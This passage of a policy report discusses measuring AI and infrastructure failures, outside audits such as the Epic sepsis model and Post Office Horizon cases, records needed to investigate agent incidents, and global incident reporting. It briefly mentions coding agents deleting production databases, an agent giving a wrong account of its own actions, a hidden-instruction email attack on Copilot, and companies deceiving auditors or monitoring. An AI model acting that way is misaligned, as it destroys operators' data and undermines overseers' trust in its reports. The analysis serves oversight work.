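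The exposure would be the number of changes agents make, which operators and their suppliers could count from their logs. They would also need the number of changes people make, to show whether agents do better or worse than people. The right measure of exposure depends on the type of failure. Miles driven works for crashes, but for the Waymo stoppage in San Francisco, the number of dark traffic lights the cars encountered would be more useful.

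Data on harm could come from the outage reports that banks and cloud companies already send to European regulators, if the forms recorded whether an AI agent made the change that caused the outage. Analysts would need to measure the damage as well as count the outages, because so many services share suppliers that one failure can disrupt many of them. Suppose users lose 1,000 hours to each of ten outages one year, then 100,000 hours to one of five outages the next. The number of outages has halved, but the total time lost has risen at least tenfold.

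Small numbers also make trends hard to judge. If serious agent failures rose from four one year to eight the next while use stayed the same, the increase could easily be due to chance. If 12 failures were spread at random over two years, at least eight would fall in the second year about 19% of the time. Counting near misses would provide larger numbers, but the two years would be comparable only if companies recorded near misses the same way in both.

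The closest existing attempt to measure a trend is by Mengesha and colleagues, who studied AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms but could not reach a conclusion. Recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 between the two years they compared, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The number for large firms probably changed partly because different organisations contributed data each year. No source separated out the attacks that used AI, and nobody knew how many attacks had failed. The researchers suggest that the government authorities to which financial firms report breaches may already hold enough data to answer the question.

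## What can outside audits and investigations find that operators miss?

Outsiders can find faults that an operator has not looked for, has measured in a flattering way or has a reason to deny. How much they find depends largely on what the operator lets them see, and the findings only help if somebody acts on them. An expert reported serious faults in the British Post Office's accounting system about 15 years before a court ruled against the Post Office.

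### Three kinds of outside check

| Check | Access outsiders need | What they can establish | What they cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process audit: compare an organisation's practices with a standard | Internal documents, staff and samples of records | Whether safeguards exist and staff followed them in the cases sampled | Whether the system's answers are right |
| Performance test: compare a system's outputs with what really happened | The outputs and a reliable record of outcomes, but not the code | How often the system was wrong at those places and times | Why it was wrong, or how it will do elsewhere or after an update |
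| Investigation: reconstruct one failure | Logs, the exact software version, witnesses and, ideally, the power to demand them | What happened in that case and why | How common the fault is |

The Kiro case shows how audits, tests and investigations differ. An auditor of Amazon's processes might have noticed that one engineer could give a coding agent wide access without a colleague's approval. A tester who gave Kiro ordinary programming tasks might have found nothing wrong. Only an investigator with the agent's logs could determine whether anyone approved the deletion.

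A process audit can easily miss an occasional lapse. If engineers skip the required review for 5% of changes, an auditor who samples 25 changes has a 28% chance of seeing no violation (0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28). A sample of 60 reduces that chance to about 5%.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

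Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on their own hospital's patients in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The stays took place between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

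The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The Michigan researchers measured 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

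Epic disputed the study, partly over how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis", but he considered the billing codes it had used to identify sepsis too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, identify another weakness: the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a warning at that point adds little.

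This was a silent failure, but the Michigan team could detect it without seeing Epic's code because the hospital held both the scores and the patients' records. Any other hospital with the model could have done the same. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from outside tests of the first version varied widely, from 0.47 to 0.83.

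Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems between 2023 and 2025:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
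|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded because the model had no reliable score in time | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Independent testing can support a developer's claims as well as undermine them. The new version did better than the old one at every site, and the results broadly agreed with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

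A model with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms. Of 10,000 visits at Michigan, about 410 would involve sepsis. The model would flag about 250 of those patients in advance, along with about 1,630 who did not have sepsis. This 60% detection rate excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. If they are included, the model gave advance warning of only about 42% of Michigan's cases (0.60 × 0.70).

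A hospital needs its own test because another hospital's threshold may not suit its patients. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The choice of measure also affects the result. Michigan's AUC was 0.82 for whole hospital visits, but 0.75 when Wong and colleagues tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next four hours.

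When a model is already in use, its alerts can also distort a test of its accuracy. The study's definition of sepsis required both cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that led a doctor to order them could make some of the model's predictions look correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the hospitals introduced the new version, so this effect was probably small. The study did not examine whether the model saved lives.

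By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first. The Michigan results had been public for four years by then, and no hospital had to act on them.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

Horizon is accounting software that Fujitsu built for the UK Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. It was conventional automation without AI. Its faults made money appear to be missing from branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. The Post Office demanded that they repay the money and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

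Fujitsu kept records of known errors, and its engineers could change branch accounts remotely. Subpostmasters could see only their own branch's figures and could not tell a software fault from a theft. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself, so the organisation that relied on Horizon also decided whom to accuse. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

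Outsiders found problems several times:

- In a civil case over a branch in Lancashire in 2003–04, the IT expert Jason Coyne concluded from helpdesk records that the branch's system was defective. The Post Office settled the case and went on prosecuting others.
- In 2011 the Post Office's financial auditors, Ernst & Young, criticised the controls on Fujitsu's access to the system. This was a finding about process, and it could not tell any subpostmaster whether someone had changed their accounts.
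- In 2012 the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight after pressure from members of parliament. Their interim report of 2013 described two defects that had affected 76 branches, but added that they had so far found no system-wide problems. The Post Office publicised the reassuring part. It later withheld documents from the investigators and ended their contract in 2015.

That same summer of 2013, a lawyer warned the Post Office that an expert witness it had used, a Fujitsu engineer, had not told the courts about faults he knew of. The Post Office did not pass this warning on to the people it had convicted.

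The investigators' main obstacle was therefore a lack of power. The Post Office paid them and controlled what they saw, and nobody could force it to respond. After 555 subpostmasters sued, the High Court could order it to hand over documents, including Fujitsu's error records. In 2019 the judge ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The claimants settled for £57.75 million, and legal fees took most of it.

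The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry, has since had far greater access than any of the earlier investigators. It lists 226 days of hearings, 298 in-person witnesses and about 2.3 million pages of documents. The first volume of its report, published in July 2025, covers the human cost and compensation. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that senior people at the Post Office knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors. He found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them, and at least 59 had considered suicide.

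The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has not yet published its detailed account of who was responsible. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, the chairman said he would publish the other five volumes together because readers need them all to follow the events. In mid-November 2026, the inquiry was still giving people it intended to criticise a chance to respond. The police are waiting for the report before they recommend charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026). An inquiry this large can establish facts that a smaller check could not, but it takes too long to protect anyone from a fault that is still active.

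### Auditing the companies that build AI

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose regular outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Miles Brundage leads AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. At present, most outside evaluators have only the access that ordinary customers have. The proposal defines four levels of assurance, which show how much confidence an audit justifies:

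| Level | Duration and access | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; tests through an API and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months; logs, past incidents, interviews and partial access to a model's inner workings | Careless practices and selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
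| 3. High | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; also hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception by a company with large resources | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Only the first level was in use when the proposal appeared. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The upper two are not yet feasible. But outside scrutiny can already be useful. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents and found gaps.

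A common objection is that an audit describes a system only at the time of the review. Brundage and colleagues agree that its conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changes. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. They would also carry out a review after a new release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring would cover changes in the model's behaviour and settings.

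Cancelling a certificate when a system changes would help only if auditors could agree on which changes matter, and there is no consensus on that yet. In April 2026, a single-line instruction from Anthropic to write shorter messages made Claude worse at programming. Certificates would seldom be valid if every edit of that size cancelled them, but exempting small edits would have left a certificate for Claude valid while the product got worse.

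Auditors may also be lenient towards a company that pays them. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where the regulator had left too much of the certification to the manufacturer. Their remedies include disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a public body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. At the third level, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

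Changing who pays evaluators would solve only part of the problem. An evaluator who takes no money from the company still needs its permission for access, and the company can invite someone else next time. A legal right of access would do more to make evaluators independent, though companies would reasonably want protection for their trade secrets and their users' data.

Certificates can also reassure people too much. In finance, the public often believes that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. The levels should make it clearer how much an audit promises, but a hospital manager may notice only that a model has passed. For example, auditors at the first level might report that three weeks of tests produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, which is a much weaker finding than showing that it cannot.

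For infrastructure, the proposal's main limitation is that it covers AI developers but not the banks and hospitals that use their models, or specialised systems such as Waymo's. An audit of Anthropic would not have found the overly powerful token or the instant deletion that led PocketOS to lose its database. Those belonged to the customer and its cloud provider, so an audit would have had to cover the whole service to find them.

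### The records an investigator needs

After a failure, an investigator can work only with the records that still exist. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out which records should be available for an agent. It divides causes into three groups, all of which can contribute to a single failure. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the particular task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent noticed, interpreted, decided or acted, though the term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

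To tell them apart, investigators need three types of record. The questions in the last column apply them to the PocketOS case:

| Record | Contents | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, outside text, the model's written reasoning, and every action | What led the agent to treat deletion as a repair? |
| System documentation and access | Exact version, settings and a log of changes, with access to the model for reruns | Had a recent update changed how the agent handled login problems? |
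| Tool information | What each tool allowed, how the agent got access, and any errors | What could the token do, and did the agent have any sign of that? |

The 2025 email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how little outsiders can establish without such records. Public notices do not show whether Copilot wrongly treated the instructions hidden in the email as a user's request, or classified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues argue that outsiders would need the logs and details of the fix to judge how much risk remains.

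The Replit case showed that an agent's own account can be wrong, so investigators should check its written reasoning against the command log. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that an agent may faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from a trusted user, so the record should also show how people and agents passed on authority. Sidhu and colleagues also recommend keeping organisational records, such as who approved a change and which risks the company had accepted.

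Many of these records are soon deleted. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. One of the silent failures in Wu's personal-assistant system lasted 60 days, so under a 30-day rule the logs from its start would have been deleted before anyone noticed it.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for a limited time by default, to limit storage costs and protect users' privacy, and keeping them longer after an incident or when agents do riskier work, such as making financial decisions. Public reports could contain edited logs, while investigators could request the full versions.

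### An investigation board for AI

Investigators also need the authority to demand these records. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the aviation regulator, can compel evidence. It publishes the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot order them or punish anyone, and American law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. These limits encourage people to explain what went wrong. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board on this model.

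The NTSB has investigated some AI failures on the road, and its findings include details that crash statistics would not contain. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The board's 2019 report showed that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software kept reclassifying her and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it could not predict her path. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The board placed most of the blame on the human safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, but it also criticised Uber's safety management.

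Cloud computing briefly had a similar body. The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, with members from public agencies and private companies. Its 2024 report examined how Chinese hackers had broken into email accounts hosted by Microsoft. Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how the hackers obtained a crucial key, but the board found that the company had no evidence for it. Microsoft corrected its statement six months after publishing it, following repeated questions from the board. But the board could not compel anyone to provide evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating attacks on telephone companies.

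An AI investigation board would have to work faster than the aviation boards it is modeled on. After a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Indonesian investigators published preliminary facts within a month but took a year to publish the final report. A second 737 MAX crashed before that report came out. An AI service may change many times in a year, so an early report on the immediate danger could be more valuable than a complete one.

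A separate board might also duplicate existing work. The NTSB already covers vehicles, and NERC investigates disturbances on the electricity grid. These bodies know their industries well, and giving them AI specialists and a legal right to agents' logs may be enough for many infrastructure failures. The case for a new board is stronger for cloud services and general-purpose agents, which have no permanent investigator.

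## Does monitoring need to be global?

Some monitoring does need to be global. Sharing reports across borders helps most with rare faults in models and software that many countries use, because a single operator may see such a fault too rarely to recognise it. It helps much less with most large outages, which call for local remedies such as spare capacity and slower changes. Operators can share reports without letting an international body watch their live systems.

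### The argument for pooling reports

The case for global monitoring rests on three premises:

1. The same models and suppliers serve many countries.
2. Some faults are so rare that a pattern appears only when operators combine their records.
3. A warning from one place can prevent harm in another.

Services around the world share a few cloud companies and AI developers, so the same fault can affect many countries. Combining operators' records can also reveal rare faults sooner. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10 million operating hours. An operator that runs the system for a million hours a year will see it about once a decade, while fifty such operators together will see it about five times a year.

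One event may look like bad luck or a local mistake, so investigators usually need at least two to suspect a common fault. If events are independent and average m per year, the chance of at least two in a year is 1 − e⁻ᵐ(1 + m).

| Who combines their records | Faults per year | Chance of at least two in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One operator | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 10 operators in a small country | 1 | 26% |
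| 30 operators in a large country | 3 | 80% |
| All 50 operators | 5 | 96% |

Most of the benefit comes from pooling data across operators, so a large country can get much of it without any foreign data. A country with only one or two operators gains far more from a global pool.

The calculation assumes that all 50 operators run the same component. If half of them run a version without the fault, the pool will contain 2.5 cases a year instead of five. It also assumes that operators notice the fault, report it and describe it the same way. If they report only one case in five, the pool receives one report a year, and the chance of two in a year falls back to 26%. The same happens if they report every case but spread them evenly over five labels. This could easily happen with AI agents, since one company might file a deleted database under "agent error", another under "excessive permissions"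 and a third under "missing confirmation step".

Sidhu and colleagues argue that different definitions of an incident cause friction between countries because legal duties depend on them. They are less worried about competing ways to classify causes and harms, since a database can use several at once. They also leave open whether repeated cases of one failure should count as one incident or many. Merging the repeats in a pooled database would discard the evidence that makes pooling useful.

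A supplier may already be able to pool the data itself. If all 50 operators send their requests to its servers, it has data on all 50 million hours. A global pool adds most when the fault involves the customers' own settings, when it arises between two suppliers' products, or when the supplier has a reason not to disclose it.

The third premise depends on timing and on what the recipient of a warning can do. Google Cloud's faulty update of June 2025 spread too quickly for one country to warn another. A warning is more useful when a fault affects different operators at different times, provided they can check whether they have the fault and are willing to fix it.

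### Air safety

Mengesha and colleagues write that systematic monitoring has made aviation, nuclear power and medicines safer. Each field has good individual examples of this, but the overall effect is much harder to measure.

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The crash helped persuade the American authorities to set up NASA's confidential reporting system. The case strongly supports sharing warnings between companies, but both airlines were American, so it does not show that the sharing needs to be global.

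Pilots and controllers send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's staff remove identifying details, alert the aviation regulator to urgent hazards and add reports to a public database. The regulator's waiver of penalties does not cover crimes or accidents.

Countries also share safety information under international rules. The country where an accident happens must notify the countries where the aircraft is registered and where its operator, designer and manufacturer are based. The country responsible for the design must also send mandatory safety information to every country that has that type of aircraft on its register.

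The risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Engines, navigation and training also improved over those decades, so the decline does not show how many lives reporting saved.

Even a fast global warning can fail to prevent another accident. Nine days after the first 737 MAX crash, the American regulator issued emergency instructions for pilots in case the flight-control software wrongly pushed the nose down. The software stayed in use, and a second plane crashed four months later.

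Many customers may run an identical version of a shared AI model, just as many airlines fly the same type of aircraft. But an airline knows which parts each of its aircraft contains, while a hospital may not know which model its software supplier uses. The supplier may also replace the model before anyone finishes investigating it.

### Drug safety

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies. Its German manufacturer withdrew it in November 1961, but it stayed on sale in Canada until March 1962, and its Japanese manufacturer did not announce a recall until that September. The case is better evidence for global warnings than the TWA crash, because people in one country knew of the danger while people in others were still taking the drug.

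The World Health Organization (WHO) started an international programme to monitor drug side effects in 1968. Doctors, patients and drug companies report suspected side effects to a national centre, which sends the reports, without patients' names, to a database in Uppsala, Sweden. The database now holds more than 40 million reports. Nobody has to prove that the drug caused the reaction, which makes reporting easier and means doctors don't have to accuse anyone.

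The Uppsala staff cannot calculate how often a side effect occurs, because they do not know how many people took each drug. Instead, they check whether a drug and a reaction appear together more often than expected:

E = (reports naming the drug × reports naming the reaction) / all reports

IC = log₂[(O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)]

O is the number of reports that list both the drug and the reaction, and IC stands for "information component". For example, if 20,000 of 40 million reports list a drug and 10,000 list a reaction, about five should list both by chance. If 20 do, the IC is about 1.9, meaning the combination is almost four times as common as expected. Experts then read the individual reports, since publicity or a patient's underlying illness can also raise the IC.

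Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) examined 462 medicines that manufacturers or regulators withdrew between 1953 and 2013 because of side effects. Individual case reports supplied the evidence for about 70% of the withdrawals. Only 43 of the medicines were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. Countries can have good reasons to decide differently, for instance if one has no alternative treatment. Still, the figures suggest that a warning in one country often doesn't lead to action in others.

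The method also misses many side effects. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. At that rate, the 50 operators in the earlier example would file one report about every three years. Side effects that resemble common illnesses are especially hard to spot. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004, after a clinical trial showed it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

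Of the three fields, drug safety is the most similar to AI. Both have huge numbers of users, incomplete reports and little data on exposure. An analyst could use the same formula to find a model version that appears unusually often in reports of a certain type of failure. Wrong answers from an AI model may be as hard to distinguish from ordinary mistakes as heart attacks were from ordinary illness. The main difference is that a drug can stay the same for decades, so reports about it stay relevant for much longer than reports about a model.

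### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulators have separate systems for informing the public and for learning from failures. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which dates from 1990, rates events from 1 to 7 to show the public how serious they are. Chernobyl and Fukushima were both rated 7. Countries agree to share information about events rated 2 or above within 24 hours.

The detailed lessons go into the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the International Atomic Energy Agency runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. National coordinators write up the causes of an event and what others can learn from it. Only participating organisations can read the reports, so operators can be more open about weaknesses than they would be in public. Companies that run reactors also share information through their own association, which they founded in 1989 after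 Chernobyl.

Serious nuclear accidents are too rare for anyone to measure how many these systems have prevented. The evidence of what happens when warnings fail is clearer. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and misleading instruments led the operators to reduce emergency cooling. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn its other customers, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. Operators there made the same mistake in March 1979, and part of the reactor core melted.

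In another case, the lesson was available but had too little effect abroad. In 1999, a flood disabled some safety equipment at the Le Blayais nuclear plant in France, and French plants improved their flood protection. James Acton and Mark Hibbs, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in 2012 that Fukushima's owner could have prevented the 2011 disaster by following such international practice.

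AI resembles nuclear power least. The world has a little over 400 working reactors, each with a licence and a regulator, but nobody has a list of all the places where AI makes important decisions. A severity scale would also miss harms that are small in each case but affect many people. Separating a simple public rating from a confidential technical report would still be useful for AI, because journalists and engineers need different information.

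### What exists for AI

The most developed proposal for common reports comes from the OECD. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out 29 criteria for describing an incident. They started with 88 criteria from four sources: two OECD databases, the AI Incident Database, and an OECD system for classifying AI. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that supplied other important details.

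Anyone could use the form, including people harmed by a system. It would complement national rules, and each country would decide how to respond to a report. Perset and colleagues want countries to agree on the format early, because aligning established systems later would be costly.

Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory:

- a title
- a description
- the AI system's connection to the incident
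- information about the person reporting
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The fields for the system's name and version, its developer, the country and the date are optional. This makes sense for a member of the public, who may not know which model a bank uses. But without the name and version, an analyst cannot tell whether 50 reports concern the same component, and the main assumption behind pooling reports is that they do. A form for companies could make these fields mandatory, and the OECD allows such changes.

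National AI institutes already cooperate, but mainly on testing. Their network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (UK AISI, 2026). In December 2025 the members changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government, which coordinates the network, said the new name reflected its focus on measurement. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, says its AI centre will use the network to promote American interests and rigorous evaluation methods. The institutes could help operators reproduce a reported fault, but their network is not an incident-reporting system.

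On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning, and called rapid alert systems essential (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They also saw value in classifying incidents the same way and in sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI. But they set no deadlines and promised only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help.

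The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch government's list of 10 November had nine countries and nine companies. Two weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron put the totals at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. On 10 November, Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the American treasury secretary had joined the discussions.

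The declaration is also less useful for infrastructure because it focuses on the most advanced models. It might cover an agent that escapes a developer's control, but it probably wouldn't cover a hospital's faulty sepsis model or a traffic jam of driverless taxis.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) describes a more modest immediate request, to begin discussions. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the proposal.

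The next day, he told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The record of those industries only partly supports him, because air safety reporting also depends on promising not to punish people for many honest mistakes.

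The UN has a wide membership to build on. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the UN's Geneva meeting in July 2026 as the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with companies and researchers. Guterres said 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI. Agreement among the countries with the largest AI companies may be harder to reach. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes that the agreement President Trump reached with American executives in September focused mainly on self-regulation.

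### Objections to sharing

A detailed report can help an attacker. If a bank describes how a hidden instruction made its agent transfer money, a criminal can try the same method elsewhere. Limiting the number of readers reduces this risk, but a global pool has many readers. If 200 organisations each have a 1% chance of leaking a report, there is an 87% chance that at least one will leak it. Details of an unrepaired flaw should therefore go first to the supplier and to operators who can protect themselves, and to the wider pool after a repair. Until then, operators outside the first group stay exposed without knowing it. The risk from sharing reports is smaller for accidental failures. A report that a queue of remote requests grew too long helps an attacker much less than a description of how to make a bank's agent transfer money.

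Trade secrets are easier to protect, because a useful report can identify the model version, the type of failure and the conditions without including code or training data. Companies may still object to revealing which supplier they use, or how often its product fails. A trusted body could replace company names with codes, as long as the same model always had the same code.

Personal data can usually stay with the operator, which would send a description of the failure and keep the conversation logs for an investigator. This works less well for unusual cases, since the description might be enough for a neighbour to recognise a patient with a rare disease in a small town.

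Liability may be the biggest obstacle. A writer on the AI Incident Database's website reports that, after eight years, the network of databases has not materialised as its founders hoped. Companies know the most about their own failures, but recording a harm may help someone sue them. Governments could bar courts from using voluntary safety reports as evidence, but they should not extend that protection to the underlying records, the kind of records the British subpostmasters needed to win their case.

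Some people will fear state surveillance, with good reason if "monitoring" means access to live systems. Governments could use that access to read what people ask a chatbot or to study a rival's electricity grid. A pool of written reports poses a much smaller risk, because each operator decides what to share. Even so, a government may refuse to tell a rival how its power stations fail. Nuclear power offers some reassurance, since American and Soviet operators joined the same safety association in 1989, before the Cold War ended.

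Most of the work would fall to the organisations that write the reports. If a global body received 20,000 reports a year and spent two hours on each, it would need about 24 full-time analysts. If operators spent 20 hours investigating and writing up each case, they would need about 240 people between them. An industry as large as AI can afford that many staff, but a small hospital or start-up might struggle with even one report, so the form for minor incidents would have to be short.

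A single body would also make mistakes, like the inconsistent labels in the OECD's monitor, and many countries might repeat them. Statistical checks would add false signals. If analysts test 10,000 combinations of model and failure, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking suspicious by accident, they would get about 250. Independent researchers should therefore have enough access to repeat the analysis, and nobody should withdraw a system because of a statistical signal alone.

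### The case for local remedies

The strongest reason to doubt the value of global monitoring is that most of the outages and agent failures described above had familiar local remedies, such as more remote workers at Waymo, peer review at Amazon and delayed deletions at Railway. None of these remedies depended on a report from another country.

Public warnings have also failed to prevent repeat failures. PocketOS lost its database nine months after the Replit case, data centres dropped off the grid again after NERC's review, and many hospitals kept Epic's first sepsis model despite its poor published results. Another incident database would not have solved these problems unless it had also made somebody responsible for acting.

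A rough comparison shows how much local remedies can achieve. Suppose the fault in the pooling example would cause ten outages in two years, with the second occurring after about five months on average. If a warning then goes out and half the operators immediately fix the fault, about six of the ten outages will still happen. Now suppose there is no warning, but every operator separates its systems so that an outage reaches only a tenth of its users. All ten outages will happen, but the total harm will fall by 90%. The separation will also limit the harm from many other faults, including undiscovered ones.

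This comparison favours local remedies because it concerns a visible outage. If the fault instead makes a medical model miss a disease, separate systems that run the same model will all miss it, and spare capacity will not help. Each hospital may see too few cases to notice, but pooled records could reveal the pattern, as they do for drug side effects.

Operators may also spend too little on local remedies when a failure mostly harms other people. For example, a bank pays for spare servers, but its customers lose time when payments stop. Shared records can help a regulator decide which precautions to require by showing which ones worked elsewhere. Using global data this way is slower than sending an emergency alert, but it does not depend on reaching an operator before the next failure.

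### Central, federated and sector-by-sector designs

A global system could take several forms:

| Design | How it would work | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Operators everywhere report to one international body | Analysts can search every report in one format | Rival countries must agree to it, and its errors affect everyone |
| Federated | National and independent databases keep their own reports and exchange agreed parts | It can start without every country | It depends on members sharing data and using matching terms |
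| Sector by sector | Regulators for energy, health, transport and other fields pool reports within each field | The analysts understand the industry | They may miss a fault in a model that several industries share |

The central design gains the most from pooling but is the least likely to happen soon. Even a partial pool is valuable. If 30 of the 50 operators in the earlier example were in countries that refused to join, the remaining 20 would still see two faults a year on average, with a 59% chance of at least two in a given year.

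A sector-by-sector system could build on existing regulators, and it suits failures that depend on local equipment, such as the way data centres leave the grid. It is weaker for general-purpose models. If the 50 operators were spread equally over five sectors, each sector would see an average of one fault a year, and its chance of seeing two or more would fall to 26%. The hospital and banking regulators might then each see a single case and dismiss it.

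Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, favour a federated system that combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. A presentation on NIST's website also recommends many databases that share their data, and lists about 23 organisations already involved in incident reporting. Sharing data among 20 databases would take 190 separate arrangements if each pair made its own, but with a common format each database would have to convert its records only once.

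A common format will not help if the reports are not shared. Mengesha and colleagues point out that even within the EU, nobody has to combine or publish the AI incident reports that different authorities receive. A federated system would need a legal duty to exchange certain fields, or enough protection from lawsuits that companies would share them willingly.

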